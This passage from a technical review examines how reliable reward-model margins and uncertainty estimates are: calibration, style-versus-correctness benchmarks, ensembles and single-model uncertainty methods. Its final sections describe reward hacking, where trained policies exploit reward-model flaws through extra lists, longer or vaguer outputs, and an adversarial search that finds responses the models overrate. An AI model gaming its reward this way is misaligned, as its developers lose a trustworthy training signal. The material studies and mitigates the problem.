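For linear heads, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how feature differences vary in the two datasets. In the example with length and citations, suppose half the test pairs differ by one unit of length and the other half by one unit of citations. Two models that disagree only about citations differ on 4 of the 10,004 training pairs but on half the test pairs, so λ is about 0.0008. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on margin error that is proportional to 1/λ, so halving λ doubles the bound.

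They then trained four linear heads, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four heads on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
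| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety. The models trained on them learned wider margins than the model trained on SHP but were less accurate on UltraFeedback's general instructions. Their connectivity was also much lower. So wide margins after training didn't ensure accuracy on another dataset.

A margin of 10.8, read as log-odds, means odds of about 49,000 to 1. Margins this large probably reflect separable training data, since a head with thousands of weights can rank nearly all of 10,000 pairs correctly.

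Connectivity explains only part of the difference in accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did slightly better. The UltraFeedback model should have a connectivity near 1, since its training and test pairs come from the same source, but the estimate is about 0.0009, lower than for SHP. Connectivity is a worst case over thousands of features, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs, so the absolute values may mean little. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

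In the team's synthetic experiments, where they knew the true scores, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high. Connectivity is therefore more useful for flagging unreliable margins than for confirming reliable ones.

### When style points the wrong way

A pair of responses can be unfamiliar to a reward model even if both are in fluent English on an everyday topic. In most preference data, longer and better-formatted answers win more often than they lose. A pair in which the plain answer is right and the polished one is wrong reverses that pattern.

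*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around such reversals, with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. The right and wrong answers to most prompts come from the same language model, GPT-4o, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. For general knowledge, the researchers inserted factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and checked them automatically.

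It then prepared three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. In the three "easy" pairs the right answer has the richer style, in the three "normal" pairs the styles match, and in the three "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the richer style.

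In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer, 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The extra clause changed the score 19 times as much as the factual error did. But all three margins are small, and under the logistic formula the model would be only 54% confident that the longer wrong answer was better than the correct one. Low accuracy on hard pairs therefore doesn't by itself prove high confidence in wrong answers.

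Of the 20 models with the best overall scores in 2024, 13 scored below 50% on the hard pairs. One of the other seven, SOLAR, scored 69.4% on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones, so it seems to have had the opposite bias, towards plain answers. The first two rows of the table are from Liu and colleagues, and the rest are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
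| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with 14 million more pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model's accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Rescaling can't calibrate margins like these, because the logistic formula gives the higher-scoring response a probability of at least 50% at any temperature. The ECE on the hard maths pairs therefore can't fall below 21.6%.

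The newest Skywork models have largely overcome the problem. Their developers trained them on 26 million pairs, which human annotators and language models helped select from a pool of 40 million. For the last model in the table, they added the 14 million discarded pairs with the labels reversed. *Skill-RM* (2026), which has a language model follow written evaluation procedures, reports an overall score of 91.5% on RM-Bench, just below the 92.8% of the second-best Skywork model. Several reward models that reason in writing before they score do worse, with 60 to 76% on hard pairs in a comparison by *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

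Standard training on a smaller dataset still produces the old pattern of lower accuracy on harder pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry model with 9 billion parameters on an earlier public Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs. Its accuracy over five runs averaged 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. They argue that this is partly due to the data, in which style does predict which response people chose.

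They then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the easy and hard pairs. They chose weights that should make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and trained it again with those weights. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on hard pairs, fell to 73.6% on easy pairs, and barely changed on normal pairs, at 69.1%.

If margins are normally distributed with the same spread in all three subsets, we can use these figures to estimate roughly how much correctness and style each affect them. Before the reweighting, being correct raised a response's margin by about 0.54 standard deviations, and having the richer style raised it by about 0.67. Afterwards, the effects were about 0.50 and 0.23. The margins depended less on style, but the model was no better at recognising correct answers. Because the weights were chosen using RM-Bench itself, the gain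 might be smaller for other kinds of misleading style. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

### Calibration on new data

Most of these results give only accuracy, but *RewardUQ* measures calibration on a second dataset and finds it fairly good. It chose training settings that kept the ECE at or below 5% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, then tested the models on RewardBench, where the ECE mostly stayed below 10%. It computed the ECE separately for each of RewardBench's four categories before averaging, so overconfidence in one category couldn't cancel underconfidence in another.

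The results probably differ from those on RM-Bench's hard pairs because the kind of change is different. Liu and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks often take the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker one. On such pairs, a reward model that has learned to reward polished writing will often score the better response higher just because it is more polished, so its margins can look calibrated even on a dataset it has never seen.

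Peng and colleagues report a low ECE only for the normal pairs of RM-Bench. A curve fitted to the margins of the first model in the table above on those pairs would give probabilities averaging about 75%. If the model's margins were equally wide on the hard pairs, where it is right 46.6% of the time, the same curve would be overconfident there by about 28 points.

Process reward models show the same weakness. *Know What You Don't Know* finds that they overestimate the chance of success more on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, than on easier ones. Standard recalibration methods did poorly on those problems, but fine-tuning the models removed most of the bias.

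Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether recalibration carries over to a new kind of task. They used eight small LLM judges that state a probability that an answer is correct, so the results apply to margins only by analogy. The judges graded answers in eight domains, including maths, code and summarisation. For each judge and each ordered pair of domains (448 combinations), Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to the other. The table gives the average Brier score, where lower is better, and how often the correction made it worse.

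| Correction | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.250. Only the temperature fitted on the new domain beat that, so the temperatures helped mainly by removing unjustified confidence. Each test used 24 answers, so only the averages are informative. For four stronger judges, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases.

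Importance weighting, a standard way to adapt a correction without new labels, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. Exact weights are enough if the old data cover the new domain and the chance of being correct, given the full input, is the same in both domains. Here the weighting changed nothing. A simple classifier could usually tell the two domains' questions apart perfectly, so there were no suitable old examples to emphasise.

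Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled examples alone, unless it assumes something about how the domains are related. Suppose two possible domains have identical inputs and scores, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method must return the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. By the same reasoning, a developer without labels can establish that new pairs look different from the training pairs, but not whether a margin of 2 still means an 88% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred.

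## Do ensembles and other measures of model uncertainty do better?

Because a single margin can't separate disagreement between people from gaps in the model's knowledge, developers often turn to ensembles. They train several reward models on the same preferences and vary only random choices, such as the starting weights of the head or the order of the data. All the members fit the training pairs about equally well, so if they disagree about a new pair, the training data probably didn't settle it. (The ensembles of Halpern and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to reproduce disagreement between people.)

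### When scores differ but margins agree

Suppose three members of an ensemble score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Response B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores vary widely, but all three models give A the same 73% chance of being preferred. Their scores differ only by an additive constant, which Bradley-Terry training leaves free. The standard deviation of 2 therefore doesn't measure uncertainty about which response is preferred.

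The mistake can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each score and calculates the smallest and largest margins those intervals allow. With intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean, A's score could lie anywhere from −1 to 7 and B's from −2 to 6. The margin could then be anywhere from −7 to 9, and the probability from 0.1% to 99.99%.

Raw scores can also understate disagreement. If three members score A at 1, 2 and 3 and B at 3, 2 and 1, the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 1, but the margins are −2, 0 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 2.

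This matters because many methods use raw scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute the variance of the members' scores for a response and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Other methods use the lowest or the median score. In the table, member 1's score is the lowest for both responses, so using the lowest score would ignore the other two members. Averaging is safe because the constants cancel when one response's average is subtracted from the other's.

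Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve the problem by adding to the training loss a small penalty proportional to the square of the two scores' sum. This pulls the scores of each training pair towards opposite sides of zero without changing the margin. In the example, all three members would move to 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

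Another solution is to measure the spread of the margins, or of the probabilities they imply. Margins of 6 and 10 are four points apart, but both imply a probability above 99.7%. Margins of −2 and 2 are also four points apart, but they imply probabilities of 12% and 88%. Only the second disagreement matters for choosing the better response, but both can matter for a training algorithm that makes larger updates when the margin is wider.

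### A weak signal of error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on a random half of the training comparisons. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities, which arbitrary constants added to a member's scores do not affect.

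The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving then used the disagreement between its models for active learning, which means choosing which pairs to label next. Their program repeatedly drew 16 pairs and requested a label for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50% didn't help either, perhaps because many of those pairs were close calls with noisy labels. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a similar ensemble method helped on about three quarters of their simulated robot and Atari tasks.

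To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose only to 0.36 with 42. They describe the higher figure as explaining about 13% of the variance in the error.

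That correlation is weak, though even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1, because individual errors vary by chance. Suppose errors are normally distributed and typically three times as large on half the pairs as on the other half. An estimate that identified the two halves exactly would have a rank correlation of about 0.5.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model. They never varied the pretrained model, so their experiments couldn't confirm this. They also tested only summarisation. Their comparisons came from a fixed pool, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

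### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble that can't predict ordinary errors well might still catch the extreme ones that a policy exploits. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could always check the true score. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, and in some experiments they swapped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed.

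They compared three ways of combining the members' scores, which the following invented example illustrates.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B, which one member overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| C, which every member overrates | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

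The mean ranks B above A because of one bad score, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. All three put C first.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold score never fell as N grew under either cautious rule, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

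In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as heavy, which limited the policy's improvement.

Disagreement also grew as the policy trained. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. So the policy drifted towards responses on which the members disagreed, like response B, and the penalty reduced this drift.

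However, the set-up favoured ensembles. Its label errors were random, unlike the shared biases of human annotators. It also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so no bias in them could count as an error. Coste and colleagues left larger models, and reward models retrained on new human feedback during RLHF, for later work.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretrained models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences, which also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models with different seeds. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and summarising news articles faithfully.

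On familiar data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed once one of the models was used to select responses. The table shows the average scores that these models gave to the summaries one of them had picked.

| Source of the score | One random summary | Best of 2 | Best of 64 |
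|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked the summary | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretrained model | 0.67 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretrained models | 0.67 | 1.16 | 2.35 |

Choosing from 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 points, as measured by the reward model that made the choice. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models that shared its pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models with different pretraining. When two reward models each chose from the same 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining, but only 26% of the time if they didn't. An ensemble whose members share a pretrained model therefore misses much of the disagreement that a change of pretraining seed would reveal.

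The more varied ensembles also gave better results. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% when the scores of five reward models that shared their pretraining were averaged, and to 90.0% with five that did not share it. For this last group, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the rate to 89.5%, and using the lowest score lowered it to 88.3%. Penalising disagreement should have helped if disagreement reliably marked overrated summaries. It helped slightly with the smallest reward models, but most of the benefit came from averaging out errors rather than from identifying overrated summaries.

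Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the reward models. Policies were trained on the helpfulness data, with the average score of the smallest reward models as the reward. The next table shows the larger reward model's scores for these policies. A weaker drift penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Drift penalty | Single reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
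|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers also had PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those preferences, judge the responses, and its judgments revealed more reward hacking.

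They then found that about half of the helpfulness policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries, which the reward models scored for factual accuracy, became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble didn't prevent any of these changes because its members all scored the changed outputs higher, as with response C.

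In the length example from the previous section, every ensemble member would learn nearly the same weight for length, so they would all give a far longer response a wide margin, with hardly any disagreement.

All the ensemble members in these experiments had the same architecture and preference data. An ensemble of different model families, or of models trained on different annotators' labels, might share fewer errors, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test either.

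### What averaging can and can't remove

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that explains both the success and the failure. Let r̄ be the average score a response would get from infinitely many reward models trained independently by the same procedure. The theorem concerns the policy that best balances the average score from an ensemble of n such models against drift from the starting policy. As n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches what it would be if r̄ replaced the ensemble's average, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

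The proof has two steps. First, if two reward functions give similar scores to the starting policy's responses, the policies trained on them must earn similar true rewards. Second, the average of n independent reward models converges to r̄ at a rate of 1/√n, just as the average of any n independent measurements converges to its expected value.

If the reward models' errors cancel on average, r̄ is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble works about as well as the true reward. If the models share a bias, r̄ contains it, and adding members only brings the policy closer to the one the biased reward would produce. Suppose each member's score for a response has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, and in one case every member also overrates the response by 1 point.

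| Members | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The members' scores have the same standard deviation, about 2, in both cases, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the bias.

Several problems from earlier sections are shared biases in this sense. Separable training data inflate every member's margins, careless labels shrink them, and annotators who favour longer responses teach that preference to every member. The members can therefore agree closely on a margin that is twice as large as it should be.

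The theorem doesn't show how many ensemble members a developer needs. Its bound contains a factor that can be as large as e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest score and λ is the weight of the drift penalty. With M = 5 and λ = 1, the factor can reach about 22,000. The theorem also covers only averaging the members' scores, not taking the lowest score or penalizing variance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

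### Uncertainty from a single model

Five full reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, so researchers have developed several methods for estimating uncertainty from a single trained model. The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The data determine the weights well in directions where a small change raises the loss steeply, but where the loss barely changes, many other weights would have done about as well.

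For a linear head, the matrix H from the previous section records this curvature. The method treats the plausible weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained ones, with covariance H⁻¹. If z is the list of a response's features, the standard deviation of its score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Applying this formula to each response separately, instead of to the difference between their features, brings back the problem of the free constants. Suppose one feature describes only the prompt and equals 1 for both responses. It never differs within a training pair, so the data give no information about its weight, and H has only a small stabilising constant in that direction, say 0.01. A second feature is 1 for response A and 0 for response B, and the training pairs contribute 25 to H in this second direction. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 10, but the margin's is only 0.2 because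 the prompt feature cancels.

Xu and colleagues, whose method for sending uncertain pairs to an LLM judge appeared in the first section, avoid this problem by scoring the two responses together instead of separately. Their model reads the prompt and both responses and produces one number, a logit, which serves as the margin. They estimate the logit's uncertainty with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), a method designed to detect when an input is far from the training data.

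Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer of the network can stretch the distances between inputs. A fixed set of random cosine functions then converts the model's final internal description of the pair, a list of 4,096 numbers, into new features. The features of two pairs overlap by approximately e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the pairs' descriptions. The overlap is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at 2, and almost zero at 4. Training therefore teaches the model almost nothing about the features of a pair that is far from all the training pairs.

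After training, the method makes one more pass through the data to build a matrix like H from these features. It uses this matrix to compute an uncertainty u, which is 1 when the data determine the logit well and larger when they don't, and then divides the logit by u. A logit of 3 gives a 95% probability if u is 1, but only 73% if u is 3. This makes the model less confident about unfamiliar pairs without changing which response it prefers.

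In practice the division had a smaller effect than this example suggests. A logit of 3 still gives 89% at a u of 1.45, the highest threshold at which the team sent any pairs to the judge. The team mainly used the method to decide which pairs to send.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Accuracy fell as u rose on both benchmarks. The reported p-values are extremely small, partly because there were thousands of pairs. If the test used individual pairs, those p-values imply a rank correlation of only about −0.2. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but u still left most individual errors unexplained.

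Among pairs with similar reward differences, the uncertainty was also higher on the two benchmarks than on HelpSteer2-Preference. This is the study's best evidence that u contains information the margin doesn't.

The team then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

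| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. When the judge decided every pair, accuracy rose to 92.3% and 88.1%. At the largest shares of pairs sent to the judge in the table, selecting those pairs by uncertainty achieved 86% of that gain on RewardBench with 43% of the calls, and 69% on RM-Bench with 44%.

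Some of this may arise because the uncertainty estimate tracks the type of prompt rather than the difficulty of each pair. On RM-Bench, the judge was far better than the reward model at maths (95.7% against 59.5%) and code (87.8% against 54.2%), but hardly better on safety. Sending the judge every maths and code pair and nothing else would have given an average of about 85%. That would probably have taken more calls, but comparing the two approaches would show how much the uncertainty estimate adds.

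The study also doesn't compare u with an ensemble, or with sending the judge the pairs that have the smallest margins, which would need no special uncertainty method. It shows that u is better than chance at finding pairs where a judge helps, but not that u is better than the margin.

The benefits were less clear when the team used the method to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge had handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training. It won 28.5% when the judge had handled a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, and 28.1% without the judge. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the difference was smaller, at 26.5% against 26.0% after correcting for length.

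### Comparing the methods directly

Each of these studies tests one or two methods on its own data. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a language model throughout its layers
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random features and measures how much the reward varies over 20 repetitions
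- a linear head with the Laplace approximation

It trained them on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. It started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from the newer Skywork reward models, which have up to 8 billion.

The Laplace approximation scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method. The methods that leave the language model frozen did much better with a Skywork model, whose features already suit the task. With a general-purpose model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better because they can adjust the features.

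Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Its more detailed results are less clear-cut. As models grew, they made fewer confident mistakes, though this decrease was slower than the increase in confident correct predictions. The smallest models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, but were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they made confident predictions.

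These rankings depend on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two responses' scores don't overlap. For a model with 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions, the formula is

score = (confident and correct) / 84 − (confident and wrong) / 36

Suppose one such model is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 4 of its wrong ones. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time, and it scores 0.37. A model that is confident about every prediction is right only 80% of the time but scores 0.40. The formula can therefore give a higher score to a model with no useful uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by first ruling out training settings with large calibration errors, and it acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs.

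The low ECE described in the previous section, mostly below 10%, doesn't show whether these methods do better than a plain margin either, because ECE tests the central probability, which a margin also provides. A separate measure tests the upper and lower bounds on each probability, but it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass.

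*RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method best resists reward hacking. Both of its ensembles also start from a single pretrained model, unlike the ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. The most useful missing comparison is with a rule that calls a prediction confident whenever the margin exceeds a fixed size, and it would take little compute. If every response had the same uncertainty, checking whether two intervals overlap would be equivalent to this rule. Scoring the rule alongside the four methods would show whether any of them finds mistakes that the margin misses.

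## Do margins hold up when responses are selected or written to score high?

Most calibration tests use a fixed set of response pairs, but developers use reward models to find or produce the responses that score highest. A score reflects error as well as quality, so choosing high-scoring responses favors those the model overrates, and their margins over other responses are too wide.

### Selecting the best of several responses

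Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and a reward model's scores for them differ only by independent errors from a standard normal distribution. On average, the top-scoring response will lead a response with zero error by about 1.77 points. The logistic formula converts that lead to an 85% chance that the top-scoring response is preferred, although the true chance is 50%. The average lead grows as the policy writes more responses.

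| Responses sampled | Winner's average lead | Probability from the formula | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 74% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 85% | 50% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 96% | 50% |

If the responses do differ in quality, part of the lead is real. If true quality also follows a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors, the highest-scoring of 16 responses leads by 2.50 points on average, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. The formula gives 92% for the full lead and 78% for the 1.25 points from quality.

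Recalibration can remove much of this overconfidence. Ordinary pairs from the same policy contain the same kinds of error, so a map fitted on them shrinks wide margins. But selection can also change what a given score means. Suppose all responses are equally good on half of the prompts and differ in quality, as above, on the other half. The prompts where quality doesn't vary produce 23% of single responses that score 2.5, but 33% of best-of-16 winners with that score, because on the other prompts one of the remaining 15 responses more often scores higher. A map fitted on ordinary responses would therefore be somewhat too confident about these winners.

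### What policy training adds

Training can change what the policy writes, while best-of-N only chooses among responses it already produces. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that raises its score by 5 points, and all other responses score the same. Best-of-16 picks a flawed response for 1.6% of prompts. Under the second section's RLHF formula, which multiplies a response's original probability by e^(λr), flawed responses make up 13% of the trained policy's output at λ = 1. With a weaker drift penalty, at λ = 2, they make up 96%. The flaw would barely affect a calibration test on the original policy's responses, since only about 2 pairs in 1,000 would contain it.

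GRPO, a popular training algorithm, can also let one scoring error distort the training signal for good responses. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which one unreliable score raises the group's average to 9.0. The overrated response gets an advantage of +1.66, while a good response gets −0.15, so training makes the good response less likely.

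Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used a gold reward model to stand in for human preferences. They trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on the gold model's choices, then trained a small policy on the Bradley-Terry model's scores. Those scores rose throughout the run, but the gold score stalled in the second half. So when a late response outscored one from the middle of training, the margin no longer indicated an improvement.

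They also used Kendall's τ to measure how well Bradley-Terry models agreed with the gold model on unfamiliar data. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.705 (85% of pairs in the same order) on new prompts answered by familiar language models, and 0.587 (79%) when new language models wrote the answers. A policy in training is also a new source of responses, so the same problem applies to its reward model.

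Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the features that the head turns into a score. The overall size of the head's weights stayed roughly the same during training. The margins widened partly because the features of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart. The size of the features also varied between familiar and unfamiliar data. Adding a penalty on the square of each training batch's average score reduced this variation, and the gold score then rose steadily during policy training.

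They write that the penalty pushes hardest on extreme individual scores, but the derivative of a squared average is the same for every score in the batch. Doubling all the margins in a batch whose average score is zero would not increase the penalty, so it doesn't directly limit wide margins.

The benefits were also mixed on RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets correctness against style. With the strongest penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell from 74.0% to 72.5%. The model apparently relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. A policy trained with a milder penalty wrote 39% shorter responses and won 9.0% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.4% without the penalty.

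### Deliberate searches for failures

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) deliberately searches for reward model errors, which ordinary policy training finds by accident. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above the usual level and a second scores low. It treats this disagreement as a sign that the first model is wrong.

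The attacks targeted three reward models that had done very well on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than another response but a judge preferred the other one. The comparison was a policy that had simply trained on a reward model for three times as long as it should have.

| Reward model | Overtrained policy, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
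|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from about 50 examples per method, so most have a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Llama 405B's low figure of 24% suggests that some adversarial responses also misled that judge. Many flaws, such as nonsense in the middle of a long answer, were obvious to people. Leading reward models therefore make severe errors, but the overtrained policy triggered them much less often than the deliberate search did. The policy's responses often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

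The attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another, partly because the search method favors responses that a second model scores low. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the search does not favor responses that all the available reward models overrate. The reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared errors of this kind.

A further experiment used a gold reward model to test when disagreement is informative. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy, too weak to indicate quality, but −0.70 on adversarial responses. The result on ordinary responses fits the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found on ordinary summaries, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports a negative result for selecting by disagreement. The strong correlation on adversarial responses probably depends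 on the second reward model recognising that they are bad.

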